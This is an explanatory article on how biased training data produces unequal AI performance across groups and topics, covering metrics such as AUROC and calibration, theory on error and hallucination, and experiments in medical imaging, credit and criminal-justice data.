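# Training-data bias in AI: unequal performance across topics and groups, and its effects in healthcare, criminal justice and finance

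## What training-data bias is and how performance gaps are measured

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has training-data bias when flaws in the examples it learned from make it work better for some people or subjects than for others. The bias appears as a performance gap, which is a difference between two groups or topics in a stated measure of accuracy or error. Researchers have looked for such gaps in software that reads X-rays, recognises faces, transcribes speech, answers questions, scores defendants and assesses loan applications.

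Most of these systems learn from labelled examples. To build software that finds pneumonia on X-rays, a developer collects thousands of X-rays, each with a recorded answer (the label), rather than writing rules for what pneumonia looks like. The developer then runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function (the model) until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developer hopes the model will also work on new X-rays, but the procedure does not check whether the labels are true or whether the people in the collection resemble the hospital's future patients. The results can be only as reliable as the examples, according to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*.

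Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, a stage called pretraining. People don't need to label this text, because the actual next word serves as the correct answer. But the text can still contain errors, and it covers some subjects in millions of pages and others in only a handful.

### Three defects in the data

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that the phrase "training data bias" is too broad to help anyone fix a model, because it covers problems with different causes. In their hypothetical example, an engineer's smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces because it had too few women to learn from. She collects more pictures of women, and its performance on women improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts which job candidates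 are suitable, using ratings that people gave to past candidates, and it rarely picks women. He also collects many more records of women, but nothing changes, because the model already had plenty of evidence about how raters scored women and was reproducing it.

*Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three defects in training data and quantifies each.

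A group or topic is underrepresented when its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the cases the system will be used on. Data from smartphones, for example, leave out many older and poorer people. About 45% of the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a collection widely used to train image classifiers, come from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026) observe in *Bias in AI systems* that such gaps in the data are rarely random, because people whom institutions serve badly also leave fewer and lower-quality records. Even a proportionate share can provide too few examples to learn from. If a group makes up 5% of the population and 5% of a representative sample, Suresh and Guttag still expect the model to be less robust for that group.

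Label bias means labels that are wrong in a consistent direction for one group. If doctors miss a disease more often in women, the records list some ill women as healthy, and a model that matches the records perfectly will miss those women too. With enough data, a model can learn the true pattern despite random labelling mistakes, but more data from the same source doesn't correct mistakes that consistently go in one direction. Ceccon and colleagues quantify label bias as the fraction of a disadvantaged group's positive examples that are labelled negative. Developers can also introduce it by choosing a convenient label that measures something else, such as arrests instead of crimes. Ahmad and colleagues describe a US risk score that used medical spending in place of medical need.

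A proxy is a feature that reveals group membership without naming it. A developer who deletes the "sex" column from a set of CVs may leave in the age at which each applicant began to program, which correlates with gender. *Classification*, a later chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of visiting Pinterest, which once had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A single visit isn't enough to identify someone's gender, but a browsing history contains many similarly weak signals that together predict it with high accuracy. A model that would have used the deleted column can therefore infer it from the remaining data.

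Proxies allow a model to apply a different rule to each group. If the ratings in the hiring data are biased against women, a model with good proxies can reproduce that bias without any record of who is a woman. Proxies are not necessarily harmful by themselves, and some carry information that a doctor or an employer legitimately needs. Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies by how accurately a second model, trained to guess the group from all the other features, can do so.

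### Groups, topics and averages

A performance gap between groups means that a system works less well for some groups of people than for others. For example, a skin-cancer detector might miss more tumours on dark skin. A gap between topics means that a system handles some subjects less well than others. A chatbot might answer questions about common minerals well but questions about rare ones badly, regardless of the user's sex or race.

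Gaps in performance across topics often overlap with gaps across groups of people. Classifiers trained on ImageNet do worse on pictures of bridegrooms from Pakistan or India than on those from North America and Western Europe, a finding that Suresh and Guttag cite as an effect of the dataset's geographic makeup. The same errors can be described as a topic gap, because the training pictures include few South Asian weddings, or as a group gap, because the software works worse for South Asians. Styles of clothing, names, languages and some diseases are concentrated in particular populations, so a system with little training data on these subjects can easily serve those populations poorly. To measure a group gap, researchers need to know which group each person in the test belongs to, while to measure a topic gap, they need to sort the questions by subject and ideally count how often each subject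 appeared in training.

An average can hide either kind. Suppose a model is right for 95% of the 900 people in one group and 75% of the 100 people in another. It gets 855 and 75 people right, or 930 out of 1,000, so its developer can truthfully report 93% accuracy even though one in four people in the smaller group gets a wrong answer. If the smaller group made up only 10 of the 1,000 people tested, overall accuracy would be 94.8%, and the problem would be almost invisible. A developer who looks only at the average also has little reason to care about the smaller group, because with the original split of 900 and 100, raising accuracy by one percentage point in the large group adds as many correct answers as raising it by nine points in the small one.

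Disaggregated evaluation can reveal performance gaps. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, define it as assessing and reporting performance separately for different groups of people. The results are noisy, and a test on 100 people estimates an accuracy of 75% only to within eight or nine points either way. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, warn that the scores of the best and worst groups in a finite test will differ even when the model works equally well for all groups, so researchers need to test a gap statistically before trying to explain it.

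### The measures

Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is often a poor measure because it generally varies with the base rate, the share of a group that has the condition or outcome in question. A program that always predicts that a person will have no fatal road accident next year is almost always right, because such accidents are rare, but it is useless. Two groups can also differ in accuracy merely because the condition is more common in one of them. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) therefore reports accuracy alongside measures that do not depend on how common the condition is.

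Two of those measures depend on a decision threshold. Most models produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the system acts, for example by flagging a scan or refusing a loan. Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot lower either. In lending, the condition is usually default, so a false positive is a borrower who would have repaid but is refused a loan.

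AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the condition than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the proxy test by Ceccon and colleagues, the second model predicted sex from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.998 and ethnicity from a set of US employment records with an AUROC of 0.68.

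AUROC summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, proves that AUROC equals one half plus the average of sensitivity minus false positive rate, with equal weight given to every share of the population that might be flagged. Flagging the riskiest 10% therefore counts as much as flagging the riskiest 60%, even in a hospital that can treat only 10%.

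Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. Among people to whom a calibrated model assigns a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 have the condition. AUROC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks people, and halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) links poor calibration to systematic over- or undertreatment.

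### Same ranking, different errors

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A model scores people for an illness. In group A, healthy people's scores average 0 and ill people's average 2, each following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In group B, every score is 0.5 higher, perhaps because B's hospital uses a different scanner. In group C, healthy people's scores are the same as in A, but ill people's average only 1, so the model separates ill from healthy less well. The system flags everyone who scores above 1.

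| Group | Mean score, healthy | Mean score, ill | AUROC | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 16% | 84% |
| B | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 31% | 93% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 16% | 50% |

AUROC depends only on the distance between a group's ill and healthy scores, which is 2 in both A and B. The difference between the scores of a random ill person and a random healthy person in the same group has a standard deviation of √2, so the chance that the ill person scores higher is the normal probability below 2/√2, or 0.92. Both groups therefore have an AUROC of 0.92, but a healthy person in B is almost twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in A, and an ill person in B is less likely to be missed.

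Raising group B's threshold to 1.5 gives it the same error rates as group A without retraining or new data, but no threshold does this for group C. Lowering C's threshold to 0 raises sensitivity to 84%, but half of C's healthy people then get false alarms. Group C needs a model that ranks its members better, which may require more examples, more accurate labels or more informative measurements. A gap in ranking and a gap at the threshold are different problems, and a study that measures only one can miss the other.

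Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model showed a statistically significant difference in AUROC by race, but the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) measures these two kinds of gap separately. It compares AUROC by group, then sets a single threshold that gives a 20% false positive rate across all patients and measures each group's error rates at that threshold.

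Measuring how well a score ranks people within each group can miss a disadvantage that appears when the groups compete for the same places. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, therefore compare how often ill people in one group outscore healthy people in the other. In the invented example, an ill person from B outscores a healthy person from A 96% of the time, but an ill person from A outscores a healthy person from B only 86% of the time. If treatment goes to the people with the highest scores, ill people from A lose out, even though the AUROC is the same within each group.

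Whether B's higher scores are a mistake depends on the base rate of illness in each group. If half of each group is ill, a score of 1 corresponds to a 50% risk in A and a 27% risk in B, so the score exaggerates B's risk and a higher threshold corrects for it. If half of A but 73% of B is ill, a score of 1 corresponds to a 50% risk in both groups, and other scores also mean the same risk in both. Healthy people in B still get false alarms at nearly twice A's rate. This is an example of a general conflict between calibration and equal error rates, which is also part of the dispute over COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending.

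A performance gap does not prove that the training data were defective. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ. For instance, a model that assigns everyone exactly the right risk will still make more errors in a group with more borderline cases. The absence of a gap does not prove that the data are sound either, because test records often come from the same source as training records and can contain the same errors. If doctors wrongly recorded ill women as healthy in both, a model that repeats the mistake will be scored as correct.

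### What makes an error costly

A model's mistakes matter more in medicine, criminal justice and lending than in film recommendation, because they can leave a cancer undetected, keep someone in jail for months or deprive them of a home. The people affected often have little means of challenging the decision. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) notes that many people do not know a model played any part in a decision about them, and that they cannot question an opaque system as they could a human official.

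These fields also lack a record of what would have happened under the opposite decision. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have returned for trial. The decision can also change the outcome used to judge it. Because courts assign bail judges almost at random and some judges are stricter than others, researchers could compare similar defendants who were and were not jailed before trial. As *Introduction* recounts, they found that detention itself made a conviction more likely. A risk score that led judges to detain people would therefore look more accurate if evaluators measured its accuracy by convictions.

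## Theory: why learning from uneven data produces uneven errors

### Minimising average error favours the majority

Training usually adjusts a model to minimise its average error over all the training examples. Every example counts equally, so a group that supplies 90% of the examples has nine times the influence of a group that supplies 10%. Suppose a model predicts a single number for everybody, and the right answer is 10 for everyone in the larger group and 20 for everyone in the smaller one. The number that minimises the average squared error is the mean, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11, which is wrong by 1 for the majority and by 9 for the minority. If training minimises the average absolute error instead, the best number is the median, 10, and the minority has no influence on it.

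A prediction of 15 would be wrong by 5 for both groups, but it would raise the average squared error from 9 to 25, so a developer who looks only at the average would reject it. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would leave the prediction at 11, because the model already has enough data on the minority but can't fit both groups with one number. Raising the minority's share to half would move the prediction to 15. Adding a feature that distinguishes the groups would let a more flexible model predict 10 and 20, with no error for either group.

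Modern neural networks are very flexible. Jones and Glocker (2025) note in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that these networks often reach almost zero error on their training data. A network that gets every training example right has not traded accuracy on one group for accuracy on another within that data. It can still make more errors on new people from one group if it had fewer examples of that group to generalise from.

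### Error falls with more data, but only to a floor

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for how a group's error depends on the amount of data. If the group supplies m of the n training examples, then

error ≈ a/m^p + b/n^q + c

The first term shrinks only with more examples from the group itself, while the second shrinks with more examples from any group. The constant c is the error that remains however much data of the same kind the developer collects. Researchers estimate a, b, c, p and q by training many models on different amounts of data and fitting the formula to the results. In one simple case, two groups follow the same trend but start from different levels. Data from either group help a model estimate the trend, but only a group's own data help it estimate that group's level.

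Take an invented example in which a is 1, b is 0, p is ½ and the floor is 5% for both groups.

| Majority examples | Minority examples | Majority error | Minority error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 6% | 15% | 9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 5.1% | 6% | 0.9 points |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 6% | 6% | none |

In the second row, the gap has almost closed even though the minority still supplies only 1% of the data. Here, a group's error depends on its number of examples rather than its share of the data, which was all that mattered in the single-number model. If the minority's error floor were 12% instead of 5%, the gap would settle at seven percentage points however much data the developer collected.

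The formula also implies that giving a small group more than its proportional share of the training data can improve average accuracy. If the constants are the same for both groups and p is 1, Rolf and colleagues' result makes each group's best share of the data proportional to the square root of its share of the population. A group that makes up 10% of the population should therefore supply 25% of the training examples. With 1,000 examples, moving from proportional sampling to this split raises the first term for the majority from 1/900 to 1/750 and lowers it for the minority from 1/100 to 1/250, which cuts the population average of that term by a fifth.

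The benefit of extra data varies widely. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets. When a model sorted photographs into air and land, p was about ½ for both animals and vehicles, so halving the first term takes roughly four times as many examples. For images of skin lesions from patients aged 55 and over, p was 0.2, so halving the term takes 32 times as many.

These fitted values are rough. Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different constants can fit the same results. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that such fits were so unstable that straight lines were used instead. It also proves that, when only a model's last layer is retrained, a group's share of the data can have little effect on the model's accuracy for that group if the model already represents the groups similarly.

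Extra data from other groups does not always help, although the formula assumes it does. When Rolf and colleagues removed one study's 7,401 images, all of harmless lesions, from a training set of 16,965, AUROC on the other studies' images rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

### Bias, variance and noise

A developer who finds a gap between groups needs to know whether it comes from error that more data would reduce or from error that would remain. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's expected error into bias, variance and noise. Expected error here means the average over many models of the same kind, each trained on a fresh sample of the same size.

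- Variance is the error that arises because the predictions change from one sample to the next.
- Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error of the typical prediction compared with the best one that anybody could make from the features and the person's group.
- Noise is the error that even the best prediction makes, because the features leave the outcome uncertain.

With squared error, the performance gap is the sum of the differences in bias, variance and noise. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, some of these parts can count negatively, since a model whose typical prediction is wrong will sometimes get the right answer because its predictions vary.

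More examples from a group reduce its variance. A more flexible model reduces bias, which accounts for all of the minority's error in the single-number model. Neither reduces noise, which falls only if the developer measures something new about each person. If a hospital's records predict death well for one group and poorly for another, collecting ten times as many records of the same kind will not equalise the errors, but adding a blood test result might. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a developer without new information can equalise the errors only by adding bias or variance to the best possible predictions. This can mean making predictions worse for the group the model serves better.

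Chen and colleagues tried the analysis on US census records, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed high earners more often among women than among men. That gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, which suggests that variance caused much of it. Extrapolating to unlimited data still left a gap of about four percentage points in missed high earners and eight points in false positives. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. The researchers suggest that the available features explained managers' pay better for men, and that finer job categories might help.

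A second case shows that a group's size is a poor guide to its error. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from their clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3% of the data and white patients made up 71%.

The split is hard to carry out because nobody observes the best possible prediction. For men in the census data, one method estimated the noise at between 0.1% and 4%, and another at between 10% and 19%. Researchers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, so they can say with some confidence whether more examples would help, but they are much less certain what makes up the rest of the gap.

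### Wrong labels do concentrated harm when a model can tell the groups apart

Bias, variance and noise all measure error against the recorded labels, and Chen and colleagues do not analyze mistakes in those labels. Who suffers from label bias depends on whether the features reveal a person's group.

Suppose that patients with certain symptoms have a 50% risk of a disease in both of two groups, but doctors record 20% of the true cases in group B as healthy. The records then show the disease in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of B's patients with those symptoms and in 50% of A's. Jones and Glocker write a prediction as an average of the risks recorded in each group, weighted by the probability that a patient with those features belongs to the group. If the features reveal the group, a well-trained model gives B's patients a risk of 0.4 and A's patients 0.5. If the features contain no information about the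 group and B supplies 10% of the data, everyone gets 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.49. A hospital that treats patients with a predicted risk above 0.45 would therefore turn B's patients away if the features reveal the group, but treat both groups if they contain no information about it.

Hiding group membership from the model protects B only because B is small. If B supplied 90% of the data, the model would estimate every patient's risk at 0.41, and A's patients would go untreated too. If doctors miss a fifth of B's cases regardless of symptoms, a model that can identify B will underestimate every B patient's risk by a fifth, but AUROC within B will stay the same.

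Jones and Glocker tested the idea on 11 pairings of a medical image collection with a patient characteristic. They first measured how well a model could identify the group from the image. AUROC ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. They then relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on the original labels. Where this AUROC was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly. Above that level, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy the easier it was to identify. The collections also differed in size and disease, so the pattern supports the theory but does not isolate the effect of proxies.

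In the hospital example, deleting the proxies would move the prediction for B's patients from 0.4 to 0.49, close to the true 0.5, but the model would appear less accurate on test records with the same errors. Jones and Glocker prove more generally that if the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, a method cannot remove group information that the model would have used without also discarding information that helps to predict the labels. Whether the removal is an improvement depends on why the labels differ. If B's patients really had a 40% risk, the original prediction would be right and deleting the proxies would make it worse. No one can tell from the records alone whether the true risk is 40% or 50%.

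### Facts that appear only once

A model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that statement before. A person's birthday cannot be worked out from a pattern, so a model that has not seen it in training can only guess. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call facts like birthdays arbitrary. They prove that a language model that matches the frequencies in its training text must state a certain share of these facts falsely, even if the text contains no errors.

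The proof relies on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a collection contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will be about people missing from the collection. This works because a new statement is about as likely as any existing one to be the only one about its subject. The 20% is a share of statements, not people. If the other 800 statements cover 100 celebrities eight times each, two thirds of the 300 people appear only once, but the estimate is still 20%.

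A model that reproduces the frequencies of its source will therefore state an unfamiliar person's birthday about 20% of the time. Almost all of these statements will be false, because the training text doesn't indicate which of the 365 possible dates is correct.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

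error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − d

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that give the only answer in the data to their question, and w is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The last term, d, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/w and the same share for answers from the training source. For birthdays, w is 364. If s is 20% and calibration is perfect, a model trained on 100 million examples must have an error rate of at least 18%. With one million examples, the minimum drops to about 8% because the allowance for chance is larger.

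Pretraining tends to make d small. If the model were systematically overconfident or underconfident at that threshold, rescaling its probabilities would improve its fit to the training text, so pretraining pushes it towards calibration. Later training can undo this. OpenAI found that its model GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after further training.

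For this reason the theorem applies to pretrained models and does not make errors inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program which looks up a fixed set of answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never invent a fact. The bound allows this because such a program would be badly calibrated. They argue that chatbots keep guessing partly because of how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for answering "I don't know".

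Kalai and Vempala show that the bound holds separately for each type of fact, so it can differ between topics. If half of the statements about what private individuals ate for lunch appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. The minimum error rate is much lower for a subject whose facts appear on many pages. A larger collection may not solve the problem, because it also brings in new rare facts. In collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share that appears exactly once often stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

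These results assume that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others and that the training text is free of errors. The second assumption makes the bound conservative, because mistakes in real text would add to the error rate. But Kalai and Vempala also allow each document only one fact, and they acknowledge that models might be less likely to invent facts if documents contained several related ones. They also say that their form of calibration is impractical to compute for many models, which makes the bound hard to check directly.

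The theorem also does not explain every false answer. It gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear several times, yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, whose real titles usually appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) adds that a fact's average influence on training is proportional to its frequency, so updates from more common material can overwrite what a model learned from a rare fact. A model can also reduce its average error by giving a generic answer, such as that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. That answer is right for most people but wrong for the exceptions, much as 11 was a good answer for the majority.

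Rare examples matter for classifiers too. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Vitaly Feldman (2020) considers data made up of many small subpopulations, such as unusual views of a bird or unusual forms of a disease. Suppose that 20,000 of 100,000 training images are each the only example of their subpopulation, and that each of these subpopulations supplies an average of one in 200,000 future images. Together they make up 10% of future images. If the other training images give no information about the right labels for these subpopulations, a model must memorise the labels of the single examples to do better than guessing on that 10%.

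Nothing in the training data shows which of the 20,000 will recur and which are one-off oddities or labelling mistakes, so the model does best by memorising all of them. Feldman proves that this holds when subpopulation sizes have a long tail, with many that are individually rare but collectively common. If every subpopulation were either common or so rare that it would never come up again, memorising single examples would hardly help. The argument also explains why compressing a model, or training it under strict privacy rules that limit memorisation, can harm small groups more than large ones. The argument is weaker when rare cases resemble common ones. If an unusual form of a disease looks much like a common one, a model can recognise it from the common cases without having memorised anything.

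## Experiments that change who is in the training data

Researchers can test whether a group's share of the training data affects a model's errors by changing that share. They build several training sets from one dataset, varying a characteristic such as the percentage of women, and train the same kind of model on each. They then test every model on the same people. If error rates differ by more than they do between repeated runs, the change in the training data caused the difference. Comparing two finished products can't show this, because the products usually differ in many other ways.

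### Chest X-rays of women and men

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, ran an experiment that prompted much of the later concern about underrepresentation in medical images. From 112,120 US National Institutes of Health (NIH) chest X-rays labeled for 14 diseases, they drew training sets of 48,568 images, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images coming from women. Each disease was equally common in the male and female images, so differences in prevalence could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits and measured AUROC separately for women and men.

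Larrazabal and colleagues found that models trained on X-rays from only one sex did worse on the other sex than models trained on that other sex alone. When a group supplied 25% of the training images, its average AUROC across the diseases was significantly lower than with an even split. Raising its share from 50% to 100% did not significantly improve AUROC further. The results were similar with two other network designs and in a second X-ray collection, CheXpert. They concluded that people who build medical datasets should prioritize diversity, and that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration should issue explicit recommendations on gender balance.

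Because the total was fixed, raising women's share from 25% to 50% also raised the number of their images from about 12,000 to 24,000. The experiment therefore can't show whether results for women would have been as poor if women had made up 25% of a much larger collection. It also compares women's results under one mix with their results under another, and an even split can improve those results while still leaving a gap between women and men.

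Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, examined that gap using only one image per patient, because some patients in the NIH collection had as many as 184 and could dominate the training. If the mix of sexes in the training data alone caused the gap, models trained on one sex should do better on that sex. For most combinations of disease and collection, they did not. With pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), models did better on men in the NIH collection even after training on women alone, while in CheXpert they did better on women.

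To test some researchers' suggestion that breast tissue obscures the lungs on women's X-rays, Weng and colleagues cropped off the lower two fifths of every image. This lowered accuracy slightly for both sexes but did not close the gap. They also trained pneumothorax models on each collection and tested them on the other. A large gap appeared only when the test images came from the NIH, wherever the training images came from, so at least part of the problem seems to come from the test records.

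Wrong labels are one possible cause of the gap between the sexes. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and such software can record "no change from previous" as "no finding" even when the patient was already ill. AUROC rose when Weng and colleagues picked an image with a disease label for each patient, if there was one, instead of a random image. This rise would be expected if many "no finding" labels were wrong, but it does not establish that these errors caused the gap.

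### Removing a group or mislabelling it

Ceccon and colleagues compared underrepresentation with label bias in eight tests on seven datasets. In some runs they removed a fifth, four fifths or all of a disadvantaged group's training records. In others they kept every record but relabelled some of the group's positive cases as negative. A positive case here is one that should lead to help or better treatment, such as a patient with a disease, a good credit risk or a defendant who did not reoffend. They did not change the test records, and they ran each experiment ten times.

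The table gives the advantaged group's sensitivity minus the disadvantaged group's, in percentage points. The image results come from neural networks, and the others come from logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features.

| What the model predicts, and the disadvantaged group | Original data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled |
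|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income; women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| High income; unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| No reoffending; Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Low violent crime; communities classed as non-white | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Employment; non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Good credit risk; people aged 25 or under | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Disease on NIH chest X-rays; women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
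| Skin tumour; people with dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing 80% of the group changed no gap by more than three points. Removing the whole group significantly widened only the two gaps between men and women. In the income data, the model's sensitivity for women was 53% whether the training set included all of the women or a fifth of them, but fell to 41% when it included none. A fifth of a large group was evidently enough for the model to learn most of what it could about them. On X-rays, sensitivity for women fell from 44% to 39%, the same direction as in Larrazabal and colleagues' result. Women made up 46% of those records, so removing them also shrank the training set by almost half.

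When unmarried people were left out of the training data, sensitivity for them rose from 29% to 37%, which narrowed the gap. Only 7% of the unmarried people in the data had high incomes, compared with 45% of the married people. Sensitivity probably rose because a model trained without unmarried people can't learn to predict lower incomes for them.

Removal also has effects that sensitivity does not capture. For skin tumours, Ceccon and colleagues also compared balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the share of negative cases that the model gets right. Light-skinned people started one point behind on this measure, but after any of the three removals they were three or four points ahead. Each of these changes was statistically significant.

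Wrong labels had much larger effects. When all of women's positive cases were labelled negative, the gap between women and men reached 55 points for income and 48 points for X-rays. This test is extreme because a model trained on these labels learns that women are never ill, whereas a model trained without any data on women can still apply what it learned from men. But relabelling just 20% of high-earning women widened the income gap as much as removing every woman from the training set. Relabelling 20% of the positive cases significantly widened the gap in four of the eight tests.

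Ceccon and colleagues go further, concluding that it may be better to leave a group out of training altogether when its labels are slightly biased. With 20% of positives relabelled, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight tests, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation across runs. The difference for credit risk, for example, was 9 points, with a standard deviation of 17. An average over ten runs is more reliable than any single run, but the runs reuse the same records, so they are not ten independent tests.

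In the remaining case, leaving out unmarried people narrowed the gap by 13 points, with a standard deviation of 6. But it narrowed the gap by 7 points even when all the labels were correct, so label bias can't be the whole reason. The experiments give good reason to doubt that more records with biased labels will help a group, but much weaker reason to exclude the group. Ceccon and colleagues warn developers against using the results to justify neglecting inclusion. When high-quality records are scarce, they recommend prioritizing them for testing a model over training it.

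### Wrong labels harm groups that the model can recognise

In the reoffending data, even relabelling every positive case among Black defendants hardly changed the gap between groups, but sensitivity fell sharply in both. It dropped from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants, so the model failed to identify most people in either group who would not reoffend. The wrong labels for Black defendants also changed the predictions for white defendants because the features in those records reveal race only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.69. On chest X-rays, which reveal sex almost perfectly, the same kind of relabelling cut sensitivity for women from 44% to 3%, while sensitivity for men rose slightly.

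This matches the label-bias experiment of Jones and Glocker, where significant harm appeared only if a model could easily identify the mislabelled group. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023), which first reported that experiment, also describes a further test. The researchers froze the trained networks and retrained only the last layer to identify each patient's group. Networks trained on the altered labels held more information about the group when the images revealed it more clearly, but there was no significant relationship among networks trained on the original labels. A network may therefore make little use of a patient's sex unless biased labels make sex helpful for predicting the label.

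The size of the mislabelled group also matters. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained networks to recognise dense breast tissue on mammograms. They grouped the images by scanner maker, which a network could identify perfectly. For one maker at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of the two "dense" categories as not dense. They then chose a threshold that gave a 10% false positive rate across a separate set of images from all makers.

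Fujifilm scanners supplied only 2.7% of the images. When Stanley and colleagues mislabelled Fujifilm images in the training data, sensitivity for those images fell from 92% to 75%, while sensitivity for the other makers' images changed by less than one percentage point. Hologic scanners supplied 89% of the images, and the effect of mislabelling those depended on the labels in the separate set used to set the threshold. Sensitivity for Hologic images fell only from 92% to 90% when that set was labelled correctly, but fell to 52% when it had the same errors as the training data.

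A dense image with a "not dense" label counts as a false positive when the model correctly calls it dense. To bring the apparent false positive rate down to 10%, the researchers had to raise the threshold, and the model then missed many images that really were dense. The results of 90% and 52% differ only in the labels used to set the threshold. A hospital in this position could recover most of the lost sensitivity without retraining the model if it had correctly labelled images for resetting the threshold.

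### When a group's share of the data matters

Ceccon and colleagues found that removing a group often made little difference, but Larrazabal and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy. Alloula and colleagues tried to predict which will happen. They trained networks on random samples of chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, and then retrained the last layer on 11 new sets of equal size. One group's share of the set rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The groups included men and women, older and younger patients, X-rays taken from different angles and skin images from different sources.

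For each pair of groups, the researchers fitted a straight line relating accuracy on a group to that group's share of the retraining set. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy on a group rises by about 14 percentage points as its share goes from 0% to 100%. The networks read older patients' X-rays equally well whether or not the retraining set included older patients, but the skin network was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it was retrained without images from that source.

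Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for such differences, and none consistently predicted the slopes. The explanations were that a group benefits more from a larger share if it was rare in the original sample, if the original network did badly on it, or if it had very unequal numbers of positive and negative cases. Patients with medical support devices, for instance, made up less than 20% of the original X-ray sample but gained nothing from a larger share.

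Their own explanation is the latent separation hypothesis. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer uses that list to make a decision. If ill patients in two groups have similar representations, and healthy patients do too, a rule learned from one group will work for the other. If the representations differ, the network needs examples from both groups.

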